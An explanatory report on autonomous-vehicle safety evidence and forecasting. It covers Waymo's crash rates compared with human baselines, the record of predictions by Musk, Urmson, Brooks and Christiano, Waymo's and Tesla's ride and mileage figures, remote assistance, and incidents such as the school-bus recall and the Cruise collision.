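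Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, described the problem as circular, since only deployment can settle the uncertainty that makes deployment hard to justify. They proposed that companies do as much testing and careful engineering as practical, start with small pilots, and then learn from near misses without waiting for fatal crashes. This depends on near misses having the same causes as crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that the two are closely related in difficult, rare cases.

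### Waymo's record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It drove about 50 million of those miles in the previous three months. Its data page compares its crash rates with those of human drivers, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. The counts in the last column are calculated from Waymo's published reductions.

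| Severity | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline | Difference | Waymo's crashes / expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | about 183 / 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | about 80 / 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | about 3 / 58 |

These differences are far too large to be luck. Even for serious injuries, where the count is tiny, the reduction is between about 85% and 99% after allowing for chance (arithmetic). Waymo's researchers had published the method in the peer-reviewed journal Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025, when they had 56.7 million miles of data. Citing that paper, Waymo reported a 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections.

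Rear-end collisions have fallen least. Waymo's cars have been in 88 that caused injuries, compared with 169 expected at the human rate. In the IIHS data, which run to the end of 2024, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars from behind only 40% less often, and that 40% difference could be due to chance.

### How the human baseline works

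The human crash rate is harder to measure than Waymo's. Waymo estimates it from police crash records and mileage data for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It weights each area by how much Waymo's cars drive there, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile.

Drivers don't report every crash, so Waymo also raises the human rate of injury crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the 82% reduction works out to about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those baselines are probably a little too low, if anything.

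Crash rates also depend on the unit counted. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo counts crashed vehicles per mile for both its own cars and human drivers. Comparing Waymo's figures with human crashes per mile would make people look nearly twice as safe as they are.

The choice of human baseline has a large effect on the estimated safety benefit. Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human baseline ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Most of the gap between Waymo's 65% reduction in Los Angeles and its 90% reduction in San Francisco therefore comes from the difference in human baselines.

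Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS addressed the reporting problem by reading the crash descriptions that companies had to file with the federal government and keeping only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

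The IIHS put the injury rate for human drivers in the San Francisco area at 1.27 per million miles, about a fifth of Waymo's baseline. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the difference, and much of the rest probably comes from Waymo's weighting towards the busiest streets. Waymo's rate is much lower than both baselines, which is better evidence than either result alone, although the IIHS still relied on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so the comparison can't be repeated for them.

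Both studies compare Waymo with everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Infobae reports that some critics think the results mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. The age of the cars doesn't seem to explain much. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, not yet peer-reviewed at the time, in which its bodily injury claims were 92% lower than those for all vehicles and 90% lower than those for recent models. Nobody has a good local figure for sober, attentive drivers, because mileage records don't show who was sober. "Safer than a human" therefore means safer than human driving as it is now, not necessarily safer than a careful driver.

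Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars that crashed were empty. But Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes, so empty cars can't account for most of the difference.

### What the data show about deaths

Waymo says it doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million Waymo miles they studied, but this is weak evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers. Human-driven vehicles in the same areas were involved in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have about a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes in 50 million miles. The 2.2 figure isn't comparable with RAND's 1.09, which counts people killed rather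 than vehicles involved.

At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. One or none would be significantly fewer, while two would just miss the usual 5% threshold. Waymo's three crashes with serious injury or death would include any fatal ones, except those for which it couldn't get the police report. The answer on deaths may therefore be close, though this is a rough calculation that a different mix of cities and years could change.

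Waymo also has indirect evidence from simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its researchers replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software avoids the usual human causes of fatal crashes, but reconstructing human crashes can't show whether the software would cause kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers don't.

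### How updates weaken old evidence

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that testing must start again if "a single line of code has changed". They wanted cars a thousand times safer than human drivers and estimated that verifying this would take 30 billion miles. The 3/r rule gives about 90 billion. They worked for Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, and were proposing a formal safety model as the alternative. Restarting after every change is too strict, since most updates leave most of the driving unchanged. The old miles still provide some evidence, though how much is a matter of judgement.

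Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, which makes its averages more precise, but a bad update takes longer to show up in them. If the rate of injury crashes had doubled in the spring quarter of 2026, the overall reduction in these crashes would have fallen only from 82% to about 79% (calculated).

With a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, a company can show fairly quickly that a new version is better than human drivers at avoiding serious injuries. Against Waymo's baseline for human drivers, this takes about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash, or less than four weeks. Showing that the new version is no worse than the previous one takes much longer. Waymo currently has a serious-injury crash about once every 22 weeks. If an update doubled that rate, crashes would come 11 weeks apart on average, and one early crash would look like bad luck.

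Simulation can shorten the wait, but only if the simulator accurately models how people respond to the new software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of an update that very occasionally makes the car do something odd, confusing other drivers and causing a crash. A simulator that had accurately predicted the old version's crashes could still miss this one.

### Is "safer than a human" enough?

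In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman accepts that driverless cars should cause no more harm per mile than human drivers, but calls this a starting point. He imagines a country in which every car is autonomous and annual road deaths have fallen from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He doesn't expect this to happen, but uses it to show that an average can improve while the harm falls on the people the public most wants to protect.

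He would instead set several minimum conditions and require a company to meet all of them. The cars would have to avoid crashes that a competent professional driver would avoid, obey the rules of the road except with good reason, and not shift risk onto any identifiable group. Blocking a fire engine or passing a stopped school bus, which a crash rate doesn't include, would count against a company even if nobody was hurt.

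So far, Waymo's figures don't suggest that it has shifted risk from its passengers to people outside the car. It had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, against 93 expected at the human rate, and 9 that injured cyclists, against 65. The much smaller IIHS sample can't confirm the result for cyclists, because it contains only three such crashes and is compatible with anything from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Neither source gives separate figures for children or school zones.

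Koopman's conditions would also take longer to verify, because harm to a small group is rarer than harm in general. Measured against Waymo's baseline for human drivers, its cars would have to drive about 9 million miles without injuring a pedestrian to show that they do better. If children near schools made up 1% of pedestrian injuries (a made-up figure for illustration), the same test for them would take nearly 900 million miles.

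## What was forecast for driverless cars, and what happened?

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has been predicting when driverless cars will arrive since 2013, and almost all of his dates have been too early. Other people's forecasts did better. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, a blog post from May 2019, the roboticist Rodney Brooks answered one of Musk's forecasts with one of his own and reported the views of Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project until about the time it became Waymo. Paul Christiano (2023), an AI safety researcher, wrote about bets on driverless taxis that he had just lost. The table compares their forecasts, and a few company targets, with what had happened by early December 2026.

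| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Date named | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, September 2013 | Teslas drive 90% of their miles themselves | 2016 | Early miss |
| Musk, October 2014 | A Tesla's owner can sleep until the car arrives | 2023 | Early miss |
| Urmson, before 2019 | Driverless cars are so common that his son needs no licence | 2020 | Early miss |
| Christiano, April 2016 | 60% chance of ride services in ten US cities | July 2023 | Lost; Waymo reached ten by March 2026 |
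| Urmson, March 2018 | Tens of thousands of vehicles, on his partners' preferred schedule | 2020 or 2021 | Early miss |
| Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Early miss; there were none |
| Brooks, spring 2019 | No Tesla taxis without a safety driver | End of 2020 | Correct |
| Urmson, April 2019 | Small-scale services | 2024 | Correct; Phoenix opened in 2020 |
| Urmson, April 2019 | Driverless cars phased in | 2049 to 2069 | Open |
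| Christiano, July 2023 | Median date for ten of the 50 largest US cities | January 2026 | Two to eight months too early |
| Musk, July 2025 | Robotaxi rides for about half the US population | End of 2025 | Early miss |
| Tesla, January 2026 | Robotaxi in seven more metropolitan areas | June 2026 | Early miss; two had opened |
| Waymo, March 2026 | More than a million paid rides a week | End of 2026 | Open; probably 500,000 to 650,000 in the autumn |

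Some of these forecasts are easier to meet than others. Urmson expected small services "in the next five years", so he would have been right whether the first one opened after one year or after four.

### Musk's record

Between September 2013 and January 2026, Musk made at least 37 public predictions with target dates about Tesla's automated driving and robotaxis. Of the 33 whose dates have passed, two came true, three came partly true and 28 failed (counted from his published statements).

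Musk made both successful forecasts no more than about three months ahead. In June 2025 he gave June 22 as the tentative start of the Austin service and June 28 as the day a car would first drive itself from the factory to a customer, and Tesla met both dates. In January 2026 he expected production of the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals, to begin in April. It did, though very slowly. That forecast was about production, however, and not about how well the car drives.

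Three of Elon Musk's forecasts partly came true, with Tesla delivering a weaker version of what he had described. He said in 2014 that the next year's cars would be able to drive 90% of their owners' miles, but what Tesla released in October 2015 was a driver-assistance system for highways. He hoped to have self-driving in wide release by the end of 2022. Tesla released the software widely that November, but drivers still had to supervise it. The unsupervised Austin service he promised for June 2025 opened with an employee in the passenger seat.

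Most of the 28 failures are forecasts of the same event, a Tesla that can drive almost anywhere without supervision. Because that event hasn't happened, every repetition counts as another miss. Someone who made the same forecast only once would have a much better-looking record without having understood the problem any better.

Musk allowed less time in his later predictions, although we would expect someone who learns from missed dates to allow more. Five of nine predictions from 2013 to 2016 gave about two or three years, while nine of ten from 2019 to 2023 named the end of the year in which they were made. He also missed his most distant date, set in October 2014, which was that people would be able to sleep at the wheel in 2023.

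Musk knew about the tail. In May 2017 he said that making a car work 99.9% of the time was not the hard part, because nobody would want to fall asleep in a car that crashed one time in a thousand. He still expected people to be able to sleep in their Teslas in about two years. So overlooking the need for more than 99.9% reliability can't explain all of his premature forecasts.

It is also unclear how far Musk meant these statements as forecasts. Tesla investors sued in 2023, claiming that the company had misled them about its progress. Tesla's lawyers argued that Musk's remarks were "corporate puffery", meaning optimism too vague for an investor to rely on, and a judge later dismissed the case in September 2024.

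### Predictions due by December 2026

Four of Musk's predictions have deadlines at the end of 2026. His October 2024 prediction that Tesla would have the Cybercab in production in 2026 has already come true. The other three will almost certainly fail.

In April 2025, Elon Musk predicted that millions of Teslas would be driving fully autonomously in the second half of 2026. At the beginning of December, the Robotaxi fleet had a little over 1,300 cars, according to a Robotaxi Tracker count reported in UA.News' *Tesla robotaxis surpass 10 million autonomous miles*. Even two million cars, the least that "millions" could mean, would be about 1,500 times as many.

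In July 2025 Elon Musk said that owners would "confidently" be able to add their own cars to Tesla's robotaxi fleet in 2026. Tesla now expects the first of them in about the second quarter of 2027, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026). The promise is also narrower, since these cars would drive unsupervised only in Tesla's Robotaxi zones. In July 2025 Musk had promised investors unsupervised driving for personal use in some areas by the end of that year, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026).

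In the last of the four forecasts, made in January 2026, Musk expected fully autonomous Teslas in a quarter to a half of the United States by the end of the year, including dozens of major cities. In late November, Tesla was running unsupervised cars in eight metropolitan areas, five in Texas and three in Florida, and most of its zones covered only part of the city. It still planned to open in more places before January, but it would have to triple the number of areas within weeks to reach even two dozen.

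Tesla's own schedule has slipped too. In January it told investors that Robotaxi would reach Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas by the end of June, according to The Standard's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). Robotaxi launched on time only in Dallas and Houston. It reached the three Florida cities in July, but still had not launched in Phoenix or Las Vegas in November.

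The Standard also reports that Tesla has changed how it talks about the problem. Before the Austin launch, Musk called the technology "a general solution that works anywhere" and contrasted it with Waymo's city-by-city approach. By July 2026, his executives were explaining why Tesla, too, was expanding one city at a time. One of them cited local regulation, and the finance chief mentioned "kinks" in both the software and the operations.

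Musk has often named regulators as the main uncertainty in his forecasts. But on Tesla's October 2026 earnings call, the company's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, acknowledged that the main obstacles to expansion were still technological, ABC Color reports. He thought they might become mostly regulatory in the first or second quarter of 2027.

### Urmson's 30 to 50 years

Urmson is the best-known example of an insider who turned cautious. The journalist Victor Luckerson, quoted by Brooks, wrote that Urmson had once hoped driverless cars would be so plentiful by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a driver's licence. By 2019 Urmson was running Aurora, a self-driving start-up, and expected driverless cars to join the roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years".

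Brooks took this as an estimate for Level 5, a car that can go anywhere a human driver can, and used it to argue that general AI must be further away still. A reader objected in the comments under his post, quoting an interview in which Urmson had said that small-scale deployments would come in the next five years and that the technology would then "phase in over the next 30 to 50 years". The long estimate was therefore for the spread of driverless cars, not the first service. Brooks replied, also correctly, that the early deployments would be in limited areas and wouldn't be Level 5.

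The same reader collected other, less cautious statements by Urmson. In March 2018 he said Aurora's partners would like to see the technology in 2020 or 2021, and that this would mean tens of thousands of vehicles. A year later he expected tens of thousands on the road over the next five years. At the end of 2026, almost three years after that period ended, Waymo and Tesla had about 5,100 cars between them. Urmson was right about when small services would open, but he expected them to grow much faster than they did.

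In response to Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis, Brooks predicted that there would be no Tesla taxis on December 31, 2020. To count, a car had to have no safety driver, let members of the public choose the destination and pay, and drive on regular streets among ordinary traffic. He was right, and Tesla didn't start running cars in Austin without an employee inside until 2026.

The technology in 2019 gave him good reason for doubt. Luckerson reported that Uber was aiming for one intervention by its safety drivers every 13 miles and was far from reaching that target.

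Some of Brooks's pessimism has held up less well. He predicted that autonomy would arrive within Urmson's time frame "but only in modified geographies", after cities had changed their roads to suit the cars. That may yet be true of Level 5, but Waymo's service now operates in 15 US cities, on streets its cars share with human drivers.

### Christiano's bets

In early 2016, Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He then made about a dozen similar bets, because everyone he spoke to disagreed with him. In April 2016 he put the probability at 60%. He lowered it to between 50% and 60% in mid-2017, and to below 50% by 2018.

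His main argument was that seven years is a long time and that people extrapolate too confidently from what a technology can't yet do. He had spent 10 to 20 hours learning about the field and one or two hours on the forecast. He says he bet to stake out a position. He put his chance of winning at 60%, which at even odds gives an expected profit of only 20% of the amount he bet.

By July 2023 he thought only Phoenix might meet the conditions, and he paid up. The same event decided all of the dozen bets, so they count as one piece of evidence.

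Christiano now thinks that with more experience he would have said 30% to 40% on the evidence available in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. Probabilities are usually scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The event didn't happen, so 60% scores 0.36, 35% scores about 0.12 and 10% scores 0.01, much the best of the three. But Christiano argues that chance played a large part in the timing. The pandemic set ride-hailing back, for instance, and a slightly better system could have spread much faster. A single outcome isn't enough to tell whether he is right.

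Later events partly support him. Waymo reached ten cities by March 2026, less than three years after his deadline. Counting from April 2016, that took ten years rather than the little over seven he had allowed, or about 1.4 times as long. His forecast was too early, but it missed by far less than Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis in 2020.

By Christiano's account, people in the field were less optimistic than is commonly believed. Almost everyone he talked to thought 50% was too high, and the three people he asked who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. He thinks the impression of wild optimism comes from company valuations, vague headlines and Musk, and that the valuations could have made sense even if investors thought success fairly unlikely. This is his recollection of his own conversations, not a survey, and people who agreed with him would have had no reason to bet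 against him. Still, it suggests that the forecasts people remember may not represent what specialists believed.

### Ten of the 50 largest cities

A commenter on Christiano's post asked whether he would take the same bet at even odds for July 2028. He said yes, and gave a median of two and a half years, or about January 2026, for a stricter event, in which a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. He said the estimate was not very stable, since he had raised it from two years within a minute of posting.

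Waymo's ten cities in March 2026 were Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta, Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. Nine of them rank in the top 50 by population. Orlando is too small, with only a little over 300,000 people within its city limits. San José is large enough, and would make ten if Waymo's Bay Area service had reached it by then and if it counts separately from San Francisco.

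If San José is not counted, Waymo passed the test by September 1 at the latest. A table in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) shows that it had added Nashville, Denver and San Diego by then, bringing the count to twelve. (It opened in Tampa on the same day, but Tampa is close to the bottom of the 50.) Christiano's median was therefore between two and eight months too early. A median should be too early about half the time, so this is a good result, especially for someone who said he knew nothing beyond the companies' public announcements.

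The exact date depends on what counts as the public being able to hail a car. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported that Waymo was letting people in gradually after tens of thousands had signed up. In 2023, a commenter on Christiano's post had argued that San Francisco shouldn't count because riders there had to join a waiting list.

Some of the original bets set a harder condition, requiring the service to cover more than half of the commutes in each city. Christiano proposed calculating coverage by multiplying the share of days when the weather lets the cars run by the share of commutes that start and end in the service area. His median forecast for ten such cities was three and a half years, or about January 2027.

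That date will almost certainly pass too. San Francisco probably meets the condition, but in September Waymo's zone in Houston, a city of more than 600 square miles, covered about 50. Its Dallas zone was also about 50 square miles, and its San Antonio zone a little over 60. These zones may include the busiest districts, but they probably don't contain both ends of most commutes.

### Waymo's rides

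Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. It reached 100,000 that August and 150,000 by the end of October, according to OODA Loop's *Alphabet’s Waymo Logging 150,000 Robotaxi Rides And 1 Million Miles A Week* (2024). By March 2026 it was giving 500,000. By these figures, weekly rides doubled in about three months at first, but took closer to ten months to double after October 2024. In October 2026 Waymo still said only that it gave more than 500,000 a week.

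Herger estimates a much higher total for Waymo, about 4 million rides a month, or about 920,000 a week. He scales up from 1.4 million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area, which has just under a third of the company's cars.

California's official data contradict Herger's starting figure of 1.4 million. Waymo gave a record 1,528,823 driverless rides across the state in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to Public Utilities Commission filings reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That total includes Los Angeles, where Waymo has more than 900 cars. Herger's figure probably covers all of California.

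His fleet table gives a better estimate. About 2,100 of Waymo's 3,800 cars were in San Francisco and Los Angeles. If the cars in other states gave as many rides each as those, the September total would be about 650,000 a week. Cars in newly opened cities probably give fewer, so the true figure should be between 500,000 and 650,000. Weekly rides would then need to grow by at least half in three months to reach Waymo's target of a million by the end of the year.

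In California, growth has slowed. Ridership in September was 50% higher than in September 2025 but only about 8% above the previous weekly peak, in April. Waymo gave 4.08 million rides there in the third quarter, 3% fewer than in the second. Hubbard links the weak summer to Waymo's decision to stop using freeways for more than two months. Waymo began gradually restoring access at the end of July. An operating domain can therefore shrink as well as grow, which a forecaster who counts only new cities will miss.

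Waymo's cars are also driving a larger share of their miles without passengers. In California, that share rose from 41.1% in the second quarter to 47.9% of 33.3 million miles in the third. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may be growing faster than demand or that Waymo may be positioning cars for new areas, but the data don't show which.

The same filings show how often Waymo's cars needed remote assistance, which Karpathy could only guess at. Staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, or about 4 times for every 100 rides. If each stop had interrupted a different ride, 96% of rides would have needed no help, which is between one and two nines. The true share is probably higher, because some of the stopped cars must have been empty. Waymo's cars are in a crash involving a serious injury or death only about once in 90 million miles. So the service became safe enough to open to the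 public while its cars still needed help fairly often.

### Tesla's unsupervised miles

Tesla is much smaller but growing faster. When it reported its 380,000 unsupervised miles in July 2026, an analyst asked why it had dozens of cars on the road instead of hundreds. Elluswamy answered that the growth was "literally exponential" and still in its early stage. He was right for the next two months. The total passed a million by September 3, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026), and was close to 2 million at the end of the month, so it was doubling about every four or five weeks.

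Waymo's cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, they cover 2 million miles in about half a week.

In early December Tesla announced more than 10 million autonomous miles. According to UA.News, it didn't say whether the figure included supervised rides or testing before the service opened. Some of the miles were almost certainly supervised, because in July about 85% of Tesla's paid miles still had a monitor in the car. If every mile were unsupervised, Tesla would have driven 8 million of them in nine weeks, which works out to about 100 miles a day for each of its 1,300 cars. That is possible, since Waymo's cars average more, but Tesla had far fewer cars at the start of the nine weeks.

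### China and the share of all ride-hailing

Apollo Go, owned by the internet company Baidu, is the largest Chinese service with recent figures. In its third-quarter results, Baidu (2026) said that the service had reached 30 cities worldwide by October and that its cars had driven about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the quarter. That is about 21 million miles, less than half of what Waymo drives in three months. Not all of that distance was driverless. In August, Baidu announced that about 240 million of its 350 million kilometres to date had been fully driverless.

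Baidu's Apollo Go gave 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the company's announcement of road tests in London. That is almost 250,000 a week, about half of Waymo's number at the time. Two other Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, also run paid services, so the Chinese total is higher than Apollo Go's alone.

Driverless cars still provide a tiny share of ride-hailing trips. Uber provides more than a million passenger trips an hour worldwide, according to Liberal.gr, which is about as many in half an hour as Waymo provides in a week. By simple arithmetic, Waymo and Apollo Go together provide roughly 0.5% as many rides as Uber, and a smaller share of all ride-hailing, since Uber has large competitors. Driverless cars' share is higher in the United States, where Waymo provides all its rides, and higher still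 in a city such as San Francisco.

The revenue is small too. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and other businesses, brought in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, or 0.29% of Alphabet's revenue, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). The division lost $2.05 billion that quarter, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier.

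## What filled the years between the first good drive and a public service?

Waymo opened a public driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, six or seven years after Karpathy's faultless ride. It then took more than five years to reach ten cities. Reliability was the main obstacle in the first period. Cost, permits and public opposition mattered more in the second, though rare situations kept causing trouble.

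### What engineers had to solve

A driverless car first has to detect and identify what is around it, a task engineers call perception. Darkness is a smaller problem for Waymo than for a company that relies on cameras alone, because Waymo's cars also carry lidar, which measures distances with its own laser pulses. Gaps in the training data can cause stranger failures. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data left out rain and construction zones. More recordings can fill such gaps. Waymo responded to flooding by pausing service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026, because its cars were driving into flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

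The software also has to predict what other road users will do, including people it can't yet see. In January 2026, a Waymo car near a Santa Monica elementary school hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, according to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries. Slowing down near parked cars reduces this risk, but few people would use a taxi that drove very slowly past all of them.

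In an unprotected left turn, a car crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow, so the software has to predict whether other drivers will give way. Customs differ from place to place. Koopman mentions the "Pittsburgh Left", in which the first driver waiting to turn goes ahead of the oncoming traffic when the light changes. A company can route its cars around the worst turns, but this makes trips longer. Waymo's large reduction in injury crashes at intersections suggests that its cars now handle most turns well.

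Emergency scenes are still a problem for driverless cars, which can block a fire engine by stopping where it would normally be safe to stop. In July 2026, NHTSA said it had identified a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from their makers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). Later that month, after trouble in San Francisco, a federal lawmaker proposed standards meant to keep robotaxis out of responders' way (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

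Waymo also makes detailed maps of the streets in advance. A map can help a car tell a permanent stop sign from one in a road worker's hand, but it is out of date as soon as a crew closes a lane. The car then has to rely on its sensors instead of the map.

People in each new city have different habits. Koopman's examples include residents who put out chairs to reserve parking spaces, and students who run across a busy road from the bus just before class. Even so, Waymo's expansion has sped up. It launched in its first three cities about two years apart, but added nine metropolitan areas between February and November 2026. Most of what its cars had learnt therefore seems to carry over to new places, although Waymo had also just raised a lot of money, which may explain some of the faster expansion.

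### Freeways

Karpathy's ride included highways, but Waymo didn't start running robotaxis on California freeways until November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Although keeping to a freeway lane is among the easier parts of driving, high speed leaves less time to react to anything unusual, and a car that stops in its lane because it can't interpret the scene is a hazard.

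The service ran for about six months before Waymo paused it. In April and May 2026, Waymo's software had failed several times to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California, and in June the company recalled nearly 3,900 cars. Its recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

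Freeway rides began to return in late July. On November 5 three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market that had them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Paying passengers once again couldn't take a ride like the one Karpathy took about thirteen years earlier.

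Waymo said the freeway construction-zone encounters on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated incidents". But the DMV said they came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar incidents in May. Roadworks are common in California, and anyone who counts construction zones as a single kind of situation will underestimate the work. The arrangements of cones, signs, lorries and people vary widely, so a fix that works for the closures in the company's recordings may fail at the next one.

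### Limited domains, safe stops and remote help

Waymo could open a service before solving all of this because it had ways to avoid the long tail. The simplest was to limit where and under what conditions its cars drove. Even before the ban, it offered freeway rides in only five of its 15 metropolitan areas.

Another approach was to have the car stop when it couldn't safely continue. Engineers call this a "minimal risk condition", and it usually means pulling over. Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies in early 2026, and several told him that their cars will do this if they can't reach a remote assistant in time (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*). The approach only works where there is a safe place to stop.

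Waymo told Markey that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The company had recalled 3,067 cars two months earlier, which works out to roughly one assistant for every 44 cars. When the software encounters something ambiguous, it sends the assistants a question, and they typically reply within seconds. They don't watch the cars continuously. Waymo said the software can reject their advice and usually resolves the question by itself.

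All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often people help their vehicles. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks they are withholding the figures because they would show how far away truly autonomous vehicles are, according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*.

California's filings give part of the answer for Waymo. Hubbard notes that its cars stopped for remote assistance 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The rate didn't improve even though the cars drove 18% more. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, particularly when the service area and freeway access were both changing.

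Koopman argues that this help makes edge cases manageable, and that a robotaxi service today is a hybrid of computer and human drivers. He expects training to take at least a decade to cover enough of the tail for the remaining risk to be acceptable, if it ever does.

He says the hybrid is safe only if the car requests help when it needs it, and the assistant understands the scene and has enough time and control to resolve the problem. The assistants' own mistakes must also be rare, because the car often can't detect them.

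The California figures support him on the main point. Without remote assistance, Waymo could have had up to 1,760 stuck cars a day in the state (a calculated figure), though some would have freed themselves. The figures are also evidence against the suspicion that people secretly drive the cars, since 70 assistants couldn't drive 3,000 of them. Remote assistance turns many would-be failures into short delays, and Waymo can apparently afford the labour.

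### Failures that came with scale

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), investigators wrote that similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

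Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features to keep cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 a new release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars waiting for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on.

In this case, a change to one part of the software caused a failure in another part that had been working properly. Updates can therefore add to the tail as well as shorten it, whereas the tail model treats fixes as permanent.

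Waymo finished installing a fix on November 17, but the problem continued. The Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

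At least one later incident had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a query to remote assistance to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators at the NTSB.

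The car asked for help, as Koopman wants cars to do, and the human assistant made the mistake. The assistant was in Michigan, but Markey's office used the case to question whether they had a US driving licence, because Waymo doesn't require its staff abroad to have one. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers don't handle this situation reliably.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is the right response to most minor collisions, but the software hadn't recognised that she was underneath the car, and moving it made her injuries worse.

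California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The DMV also accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis. The collision was a tail event, but it doesn't fully explain the closure. Cruise had lost the regulators' trust by the way it handled the aftermath, and General Motors was already losing a lot of money on Cruise.

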